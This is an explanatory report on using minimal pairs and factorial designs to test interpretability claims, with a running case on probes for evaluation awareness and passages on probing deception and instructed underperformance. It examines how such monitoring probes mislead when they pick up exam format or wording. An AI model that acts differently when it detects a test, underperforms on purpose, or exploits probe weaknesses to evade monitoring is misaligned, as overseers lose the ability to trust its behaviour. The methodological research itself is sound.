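# Minimal pairs as evidence that a model represents a concept

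## What it means to say a model represents a concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models, the networks behind chat assistants, looks for concepts. Researchers report that a model "represents" truth, danger, an emotion, or the fact that someone is testing it. Their evidence is usually a difference in internal activity between two sets of texts, but the sets tend to differ in more than one way. To check whether the concept accounts for the difference in activity, researchers can use a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ in the property of interest (the target property) and, as far as possible, in nothing else.

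One example is the claim that models represent whether they are being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifiers could tell benchmark questions from real users' messages, which the paper took as "suggesting that current models internally represent this distinction". But benchmark questions also look like exam items, and most chat messages don't, so the classifiers could have been detecting format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary chat requests in exam format. A similar classifier, trained on a smaller Llama model's internal activity for benchmark questions and chat messages, labeled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as "evaluation".

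### The basic vocabulary

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all the claims below are about activations. An activation is the vector for one token at one point in the processing.

A transformer, the design behind today's assistants, processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to a running total. The activation after a layer is the activation before it plus the outputs of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a small network, which works on each position separately. Information can therefore persist from early layers to late ones, and a researcher has to choose which layer and position to examine.

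An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which a concept supposedly varies. The easiest way to find one is to average the activations over texts where the concept is present and subtract their average over texts where it is absent. The result includes every average difference between the two sets, even those unrelated to the concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

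A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations without changing the model. Most probes are linear. They take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compare it with a threshold, so the weights define a direction. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

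Unlike probes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to approximate each activation *h* as *Dz*, a weighted sum of a few columns of a very large learned dictionary *D*. The vector *z* holds the weights, almost all of which are zero. Each column of *D* is a direction, called a "feature". People or other models name the features afterwards, typically from the texts on which each one is active.

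Steering changes the model's processing while it runs. The researcher adds a direction *v* to an activation *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes, for example whether the model refuses more often.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much the second run's output moves toward the first's. Repeating this over many parts of the network can identify a circuit, a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out a particular task.

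### Four claims

Researchers do not agree on what "represents" means. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, similarly holds that if a classifier detects a cat from a system's activations almost every time, those activations likely represent the cat. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it.

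*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. A person navigating by the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting the street information.

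It helps to split the word into four claims of rising strength:

1. Information about the property is present in the activations.
2. A simple probe can read the property on new inputs.
3. What the probe reads is the property and not a confound, that is, another property that varies along with it and could produce the same result.
4. The model uses the property to produce its output.

The presence of information about a property in a model's activations is a very weak requirement. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a language model's internal vectors contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information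 than the sentence does, and they contain no less as long as different sentences get different activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which each sentence is assigned its own integer and the integers carry as much information about any property as the vectors of BERT, an early language model from Google. By this measure, we know without running an experiment that a model's activations contain information about a prompt's topic, length and layout, and about whether it came from an exam.

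To test whether a simple probe can read the property from a model's activations, researchers train the probe on some inputs and score it on others. Success is a real empirical result, because a simple probe would fail this test if the activations were just arbitrary integers assigned to the inputs. The probe should be simple because a powerful one may compute the property itself from other information in the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* disputes the preference for simple probes, but the disagreement seems smaller when two claims are separated. A stronger probe gives a better estimate of what information is present, while a weaker one gives a better idea of what can be easily extracted.

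A standard safeguard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. Barez and colleagues take a large gap to indicate that the activations encode the target property. That seems too strong, because the control task can expose a probe that memorises but not one that has learned the wrong pattern. In the opening example, a probe that detects exam layout would pass, because it would do very well on the true labels and badly on random ones.

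Ruling out a confound requires inputs in which the property and the confound don't always change together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can recover either one separately. A minimal pair holds the confound fixed while the property changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, derives its direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic. A factorial design varies the property and the confound independently, so that every combination occurs. Devbunova crossed evaluation and ordinary use with exam format and free-form text, and after training on all four combinations, the error on rewritten chat requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. Either kind of collection is a contrast set when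 someone builds it to test one particular claim.

Probes alone cannot show whether the model uses the property. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can successfully train probes on activations with no causal connection to the output. Testing whether the model uses the property therefore requires an intervention, such as steering, patching or amnesic probing. Amnesic probing subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction and checks whether the model gets worse at some task. If performance drops, the removed information mattered, but if it doesn't, the model may still have a second copy of that information elsewhere.

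In practice, a probe may read a concept from directions that the model doesn't use. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a model along their probe directions, they recovered less than 5% of the accuracy it lost when instructed to underperform, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use those directions, since the steering may have been too crude.

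Interventions are also messier in practice than in the formulas. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how completely interventions in BERT changed the property they targeted and how far they left other properties alone. Every method tested traded one off against the other, and none was reliable across all layers. This matters for the order of the four claims, because an intervention can change the output and still provide little evidence about the concept if the model is using the confound. For example, intervening on a direction for exam layout might well alter how a model answers. To show that a model uses the property itself, a researcher needs both an intervention and matched inputs.

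Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. A probe that predicts refusals supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a given layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher can say that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

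### From bat and pat to language models

The minimal pair comes from linguistics. Phonologists, who study speech sounds, use pairs such as *bat* and *pat*. These differ only in their first sound, and English speakers hear them as different words, so the contrast between *b* and *p* must matter in English. Linguists who study grammar borrowed the method by pairing an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one that differs from it in one respect.

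The first work of this kind on language models tested subject-verb agreement. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used sentences from Wikipedia to study LSTMs, the type of network common before the transformer. The hard cases resemble "the boy with the keys locks the door", where a plural noun comes right before a verb that must be singular. Marvin and Linzen made the method more systematic in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). They built pairs for agreement, for reflexives such as "herself", and for words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, and counted a model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Others soon used the pairs to compare models. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) reports that one LSTM design did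 better on long-distance dependencies and another did better on short ones.

Warstadt and colleagues then scaled the idea up with the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each, in 12 categories. Linguists wrote the templates, a program filled them in, and crowd workers checked the labels. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes later collections in Chinese and German; the German one has more than 82,000 items. Using templates has drawbacks, though. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that BLiMP's sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings.

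*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, so grammatical sentences don't always get higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. For example, a model may well give a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is far more common in text than "Cordelia". Similarly, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because texts usually mention only one moon. The paper therefore defines a minimal pair as two strings that most likely express the same message and differ by exactly one error, which keeps the message roughly constant when their probabilities are compared.

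The method has since moved beyond grammar. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary benchmarks such as reading comprehension and film reviews. They asked experts on each dataset to make small edits to test items by hand, usually changing the right answer, and called the results contrast sets. A model that has learned a shortcut, such as associating a certain actor with good reviews, keeps its old answer and fails. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) compares a model's probabilities for every point on a rating scale instead of for two sentences. This report uses "minimal pair" somewhat more broadly, to cover factorial designs as well.

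These earlier uses of minimal pairs tested behaviour, by comparing the probabilities or answers a model produced to see what its outputs were sensitive to. In interpretability, the pairs have to test a claim about the model's internals, and the researcher adds a tool such as a probe or a named feature. One advantage of BLiMP was that it did not require training a classifier on top of the model, unlike an earlier benchmark of acceptability. Probing requires a classifier again, so the results also depend on what that classifier learned from its training texts.

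Canby and colleagues reused the agreement sentences of Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg to train probes on BERT's activations at the missing verb. The target property is the grammatical number of the subject. The confound is the number of the noun right before the verb, when that noun is not the subject. For the evaluation probes, they subsampled the sentences until the two properties varied independently, because a probe for one could otherwise have relied on information about the other.

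### Three versions of a standard

Should a claim that a model represents something have to survive a test of this kind? The demand comes in three strengths.

Under the reporting version, anyone who claims that a model represents a property only has to publish how the probe, feature or direction behaves on minimal pairs for that property, whatever the outcome. Under the graded version, a team can still publish without paired controls, but it has to make a weaker claim. Under the strict version, no claim counts as established until it has passed a paired control.

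Suppose a team has only a probe that separates benchmark questions from chat messages. Under the graded version, the team may write that a linear probe separates these two sets of prompts. With good results on matched prompts, it could write that the probe detects evaluation and not exam format, and if it also had an intervention, it could write that the model uses the distinction. Under the strict version, the team would have to call the original finding a hypothesis. Under the reporting version, it could keep the word "represents" but would print the paired result next to it for readers to judge. The versions also differ in how much work they require, since somebody has to write the pairs, and for some concepts good pairs may not exist.

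Each version has a counterpart in the literature, although these counterparts concern causal evidence more than matched inputs. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and recommends that researchers who make causal claims disclose the assumptions under which their evidence would settle whether those claims are true. Joshi and colleagues use a graded standard that matches claims to evidence. Sharkey and colleagues are near the strict end. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm. They also want researchers to validate probes on test data that varies along task-relevant dimensions, which is close to asking for a contrast set. Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, causal tests and stability across random seeds, but none of the six requires inputs that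 differ only in the target property.

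## What matched inputs can prove, in theory

Most directions that researchers name after concepts are differences between two average activations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, subtracts the average for invalid arguments from the average for valid ones. Some algebra shows how much of a confound remains in that difference.

### The difference of means

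Suppose an activation depends on two properties, each absent (0) or present (1). Call the target property *c* and the confound *n*. The simplest model is

*h* = *c·v* + *n·u* + noise

Here *v* is the vector that the target property adds to the activation, *u* is the vector that the confound adds, and the noise averages to zero for every combination of *c* and *n*. Over inputs with *c* = 1, the average activation is *v* + P(*n*=1 | *c*=1)·*u*, because every such input contributes *v* but only some contribute *u*. Over inputs with *c* = 0, it is P(*n*=1 | *c*=0)·*u*. Subtracting gives

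difference of means = *v* + [P(*n*=1 | *c*=1) − P(*n*=1 | *c*=0)]·*u*

The bracketed term is the difference in how often the confound occurs in the two classes. Collecting more data reduces the noise but does not change this difference.

Suppose, for evaluation awareness, that 90% of test prompts and 10% of ordinary requests have an exam layout. The bracket is then 0.8. If *v* has length 1 and *u* is perpendicular to it with length 3, the squared length of the supposed evaluation direction is 1² + (0.8 × 3)² = 6.76. The confound accounts for 5.76 of that, or 85%.

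An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal this. If a researcher scores inputs by their dot product with this direction, each input scores *c* + 7.2*n*, apart from noise. Tests in exam layout score 8.2, ordinary requests in exam layout 7.2, tests in free-form text 1, and ordinary requests in free-form text 0. With little noise, the AUROC on new prompts from the same sources is 0.99. But if the researcher compares only free-form tests with exam-style requests, every request scores higher than every test and the AUROC is 0. A probe trained to minimise its errors could do better if its training data included enough free-form tests and exam-style requests, because it would learn from them to discount *u*.

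### What matching removes

If the confound is equally common in both classes, the bracket is zero and the difference of means is *v*. Minimal pairs achieve this one pair at a time, because both members have the same value of *n* and the term *n·u* cancels. Unlike balancing the classes, pairing also cancels properties that nobody thought to list, as long as the edit didn't change them.

Hu and colleagues give a formal argument with the same structure for grammatical minimal pairs. In their framework, a single error multiplies the probability of a sentence's message by a small factor, so the message's probability cancels out of the ratio between the two sentences' probabilities. They predicted that the two log-probabilities would be correlated across pairs, and that the correlation would be weaker when the messages in a pair differed more. Tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs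 supported the framework.

In practice, the prompts that researchers contrast usually differ in more than the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building steering directions automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sets of prompts. Pairing can also remove a large part of the measurement. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a component common to all conditions dominated the measurements, so the paper bases its claims about intent only on differences between paired conditions.

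Even when matching recovers *v* exactly, a score computed along *v* still responds to the confound if *v* and *u* are not at right angles. An input with *n* = 1 then has some extra length along *v*. One remedy is to subtract from *v* its component along *u*. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) does this for a direction representing deference to authoritative sources. Before removing the direction from a model's activations, the researchers subtracted its component along an "assistant axis", which separates the model's default persona from other personas it can play. Otherwise, the removal might have worked simply by changing the persona.

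### Interactions

The model so far assumes that the target property has the same effect whether or not the confound is present. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives a hypothetical case where this fails. In it, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters regardless of gender, but for accountants it predicts yes more often if the person is a man. A researcher testing for an effect of gender would find a clear one with pairs of accountants but none with pairs of lawyers.

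An extra term captures this:

*h* = *c·v* + *n·u* + *c·n·w* + noise

The vector *w* is the interaction, which appears only when both properties are present. The average activations for the four combinations are:

| | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 0 | *u* |
| *c* = 1 | *v* | *u* + *v* + *w* |

Pairs matched at *n* = 0 recover *v*, while pairs matched at *n* = 1 recover *v* + *w*, so two perfectly matched sets give different directions. A team that wrote all its pairs in exam layout couldn't tell from them that its direction doesn't carry over to chat. With a factorial design, the team can estimate the effect of *c* at each value of *n*, then subtract the effect at *n* = 0 from the effect at *n* = 1 to get *w*. The average of the two effects, *v* + *w*/2, is the main effect of *c*.

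Sometimes the concept is an interaction between words. For example, four statements can name either Paris or Rome as the capital of either France or Italy. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" makes the statement about France false and the one about Italy true, so truth depends on the combination of country and city. Adding the activations for the two true statements and subtracting those for the two false ones leaves only the interaction, because each country and each city appears once on both sides and their separate effects cancel. That interaction could reflect truth, or it could reflect how often "France" and "Paris" occur together in text. Including negated versions, such as "The capital of France is not Paris", separates these explanations, because negation reverses a statement's truth but leaves the association in place.

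Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied factorial logic to directions for correct answers. Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so a direction for correctness may be a direction for the model's own judgement. Lu sorted answers into four groups by whether they were correct and whether the model endorsed them when asked afterwards. The usual contrast, which subtracts wrong and rejected answers from correct and endorsed ones, equals the sum of the main effects of correctness and self-judgement.

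Lu then tested directions fitted on mathematics questions on film questions, and vice versa, in four models, using only cases where correctness and self-judgement disagreed. In all eight tests, a plain correct-minus-wrong direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The main effect of self-judgement transferred, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93 for predicting self-judgement. The main effect of correctness had AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44 for predicting correctness, which is worse than guessing.

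In Lu's model, scores below 0.5 can arise when the two directions overlap and self-judgement has the larger effect, and the correctness direction may also differ between subjects. Such scores therefore don't mean that the factorial design failed. The results cover only confident judgements on questions that a model got right only some of the time. Lu also sorted the answers instead of manipulating them, so another property that varies with self-judgement could explain the part that transfers.

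The drawback of factorial designs is that each added property doubles the number of combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five optional ingredients in training small language models, ran only 16 of the 32 combinations. The researchers chose the 16 so that they could estimate each ingredient's own effect and each pairwise interaction separately from the others. However, each ingredient's effect can't be separated from a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction can't be separated from a three-way one, so the estimates are accurate only if the three-way and four-way interactions are small. A contrast set with five properties could use the same half-size design under the same assumption.

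### Properties that always change together

If the confound is present exactly when the target property is, the model reduces to *h* = *c*·(*v* + *u*) + noise. The data then determine the sum *v* + *u*, but every way of dividing it between the two properties fits equally well. More pairs don't help, because each one changes both properties.

The authority direction has this problem. The researchers computed it by comparing prompts that cite no source with prompts in which a source endorses an answer. As they note, this adds an endorsement as well as authority. Keeping the endorsement and changing who gives it solves the problem in this case. The researchers also computed directions this way, using prompts with the same question and the same wrong answer but different attributions.

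Joshi and colleagues compare the general problem to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but a magnet shows the difference immediately. For a contrast set, the equivalent of the magnet is an input that has one of the two properties but not the other. Without such an input, researchers have to rely on an assumption. Goyal and colleagues prove that an algorithm can recover separate concepts without labels if, among other conditions, each concept is the only difference between some pair of behaviours. They acknowledge that they can't verify this assumption in their case study of real refusals.

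How much this matters depends on the purpose. If two properties always occur together wherever the model will be used, a detector works equally well whichever one it detects. But it may fail if they always occur together in the contrast set and sometimes occur separately in deployment.

### What an edit, a probe and a patch each establish

A minimal pair is an experiment on the input. A researcher changes one token and runs the same model again under the same conditions. Since nothing else changed, the edit must have caused any difference in the activations that follow.

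Nearly every edit to an input changes the model's activations. Attention lets each later position draw on the earlier tokens, so even replacing "big" with "large" leaves some trace. A single pair therefore shows only that the edited token mattered, not that it mattered because of the target property, since the edit may have changed other things too. The useful evidence is that many different edits to the property move the activations in a consistent way, while comparable edits that leave the property alone don't.

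To distinguish such claims, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity a method is meant to measure. The common methods have different estimands, and a confound affects each one differently.

| Method | Quantity it estimates | How a confound enters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probability that *c* = 1 given the activation, across a set of prompts | The probe can use any confound that predicts *c* in those prompts |
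| Ablation | The average change in output after deleting a component or direction | The deletion removes the confound's share too |
| Patching | The average change in output after copying activations at one place from another input | The copy carries every difference between the two inputs at that place |

In the model with an interaction, copying a full activation from an input with both properties into a run on an input with neither adds *u* + *v* + *w*. If both inputs have *n* = 0, the copy adds only *v*. Similarly, deleting the worked example's direction, which is 85% confound, would mostly test whether the model uses exam layout.

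Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the method had established, depending on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers may use these verbs only out of convention.

### The precedent in psychology and brain imaging

Psychologists faced these problems much earlier. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to measure how long mental operations take. In his main experiment, as Roelofs describes it in *From phrenology to modularity theory*, one person spoke a syllable and another repeated it as fast as possible. In the simple task, the listener knew the syllable in advance. In the go/no-go task, the listener heard various syllables but responded only to one, such as "ki". In the choice task, the listener repeated whichever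 syllable was spoken.

Donders reasoned that the go/no-go task added discrimination to the simple task, and that the choice task also required choosing a response. By subtracting reaction times, he estimated that discrimination took 36 milliseconds and choice took 47. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt objected that the go/no-go task already involves choosing whether to respond. In the terms used here, the simple and go/no-go tasks were not a minimal pair. When Roelofs repeated the experiment with his daughter, he found the same order of speed across the three tasks. But Donders's unpublished records suggest that some of his students were about equally fast at the go/no-go and choice tasks, which supports Wundt.

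Subtraction also assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding an operation leaves the others unchanged, or *w* = 0. The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001) explains why testing this assumption takes four tasks: a baseline, one that adds operation B, one that adds operation C, and one that adds both. If pure insertion holds, adding B takes the same extra time with or without C. A series that starts with the baseline, adds B and then adds C cannot test this, because the total increase equals the sum of the two steps whether or not pure insertion holds. Sternberg points out that a published proposal for testing pure insertion in brain imaging mistakenly relied on such a series.

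Early brain-imaging studies adopted subtraction, adding a process to a task and attributing the extra brain activity to that process. Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain and that researchers should use factorial designs to test for interactions. Their example was a region in the lower temporal lobe that responds when people recognise objects. Retrieving an object's name did not by itself activate the region, but it strongly changed the region's response to recognition. In the notation above, *u* is zero and *w* is not. A study that tested only for the effect of name retrieval by itself would have missed the region's role in naming objects.

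The field largely accepted the argument. In *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price (2011) call the old way of reading subtractions "our first misconception" and report that their unit had not used a design with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. Subtraction remains a starting point. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a portable imaging method, introduces it before interaction designs. Factorial experiments should be easier with language models than with people, because a researcher can run the same model on all four combinations without fatigue or memory of the previous trial affecting the results.

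### Concepts that cannot be varied alone

Some concepts don't allow minimal pairs, which is a serious objection to demanding them. Changing "boy" to "boys" alters little besides grammatical number, but no comparable edit turns an honest answer into a deceptive one. Changing the answer changes its content, and keeping the answer but giving the model a reason to mislead changes the instructions. Intent has the same problem, since a text can only convey it through other features.

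The objection is right about deception as a whole, but less so about its parts. A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Fiction contains falsehoods that aren't meant to mislead, and a speaker can also mislead with a carefully chosen truth. A researcher can therefore vary falsehood and the aim to mislead independently and examine all four combinations. The prompts that set up the aim will still add wording of their own, and there are three main replies to that problem.

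One way to reduce side effects is to vary the wording. Suppose that each way of writing a deceptive prompt adds *v* plus a side effect three times as long, and that the side effects of different wordings are all at right angles to *v* and to each other. With one wording, side effects make up 90% of the squared length of the measured direction. Averaging over nine wordings reduces this to 50%, and it takes 81 to reach 10%. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) similarly recommends comparing a target with several baselines that share the intended contrast, so that the other differences cancel. In brain imaging, Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, used a related technique, conjunction analysis, to find activity common to several contrasts. But averaging can't remove a side effect that all the wordings share.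 If every deceptive prompt mentions a motive, the direction will include the effect of mentioning one, however many prompts there are.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much wording can matter even when the rest of the text is identical. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions for each of ten open models. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For different pairs of framings, the similarity was 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, and most of the rest was specific to a particular evaluation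 or ordinary-use framing. A researcher with one pair of framings would have seen near-perfect stability across tasks and could easily have mistaken it for evidence about the concept.

Another reply is to compare texts that express the concept to different degrees. If a side effect appears in full whenever there is any deception, it is the same in mildly and strongly deceptive texts, so subtracting the activations for one from those for the other removes it and leaves a multiple of *v*. This requires that the concept comes in degrees and that activations change roughly in proportion to it. It also fails if the side effect grows with the degree of deception, which seems likely because more deceptive texts will often give the model more reason to deceive.

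The last reply is to narrow the claim. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a procedure for social scientists who want to isolate a concept such as respectful tone. The researcher collects minimal edits, subtracts the activations within each pair, and looks for a few directions that explain most of the differences. The researcher then checks whether different halves of the pairs give the same directions, whether the directions track people's ratings of the concept, and whether they also track nuisances such as length and sentiment. If the directions are unstable or don't track the ratings, the researcher concludes that this model has no clean direction for the concept. Even if the checks succeed, Sood claims only that moving along the learned coordinate has a local effect in that model, not that respect in general has an effect.

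Narrowing the claim is the only one of these replies that is always available, because it doesn't require the concept to have any further property. For deception, a researcher might report only a direction that separates instructions to mislead from instructions to inform, across the wordings tested. This is a weaker result than finding a representation of deception, but the pairs can support it.

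## Probes for grammar and for being tested

Researchers who probed language models for grammar ran into confounds several years before anyone probed for evaluation awareness. They developed several controls, each aimed at a different shortcut.

### Controls on grammar probes

One shortcut is memorisation. A probe for parts of speech can learn that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, and then it only has to identify each word to label it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help to predict these labels, so they inferred that a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

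A probe that scored 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones would have a selectivity of 7 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer but much less selective, so which layer looked best depended on the measure.

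Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method prompts the model for labels instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Like selectivity, this measure can't expose a confound that is easy to read from the activations.

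A control task can target a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, so these probes could use position but nothing else. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

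Meaning is an obvious confound for grammar probes. Probes for sentence structure predict a tree of links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject. In "the dog that chased the cats barked", a probe could link "dog" to "barked" because dogs bark. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue by generating grammatical nonsense sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They trained two kinds of probe on normal text from three models and tested them on the nonsense. The probes did worse in every setting, and one kind recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average. Most still beat simple baselines, but for one kind of probe BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%.

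Nonsense sentences keep the grammar but remove the meaning, while random labels remove both. If a probe does well on nonsense sentences, meaning can't explain its success. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the sentences are also unfamiliar to the model, which may process their grammar less well. Cues such as word order also remain, so a probe could still find many grammatical links by joining neighbouring words.

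### Grammar probes against minimal pairs

None of these controls compares the probe with the model's own behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. The best known, the structural probe, learns a linear map *B* such that the squared length of *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) approximates the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the parse tree. The predicted tree is the one that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Agarwal and colleagues applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and tested whether models with better probe scores also did better on the minimal pairs.

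None of the three probes significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP, but two predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words such as "herself". However, a control probe trained only on similarity of meaning between words also predicted accuracy on one of BLiMP's grammatical tests, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

They also tested whether probes find the individual link that decides a pair, using four of BLiMP's hardest sets. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", for example, the verb agrees with "guests" and not with the nearer "waiter". BLiMP pairs this sentence with one ending in "donates", so the probe needs to link "guests" to "donate". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe (on the link) and the model (on the pair) both succeeded or both failed only 40–60% of the time. Two unrelated outcomes could easily agree that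 often. If a probe found the link in 90% of sentences and the model independently got 60% of pairs right, they would match in 58% of cases (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

The models have some grasp of grammar, since they got most BLiMP pairs right. They may rely on a form of grammatical information that doesn't resemble a textbook tree, and a study without interventions can't settle whether they do. But a good tree probe was poor evidence about which sentences a model would handle correctly, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend minimal pairs as the standard for judging a model's grammar.

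### The original evidence for evaluation awareness

Nguyen and colleagues used weaker controls. In their simplest training set, both texts in a pair contain the same question, whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and differ only in the answer, "Yes" or "No". This is a minimal pair for affirming that one is being tested, which is not quite the same as recognising a test. For this set and five others, the team computed a direction at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set.

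The test data came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which includes 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.829 and the yes/no direction had 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length, and 0.598 for a count of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their probe had learned meaningful features, not just spurious correlations.

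Those baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. In SAD, the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on the words in each prompt, ignoring their order, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on unseen prompts. Words such as "choices" indicated testing, while "write" and "me" indicated deployment. A probe could therefore score well on SAD without any information about evaluation. The classifier's higher score doesn't mean that the probe relied only on words, though, because the classifier had the advantage of training on SAD's own labels.

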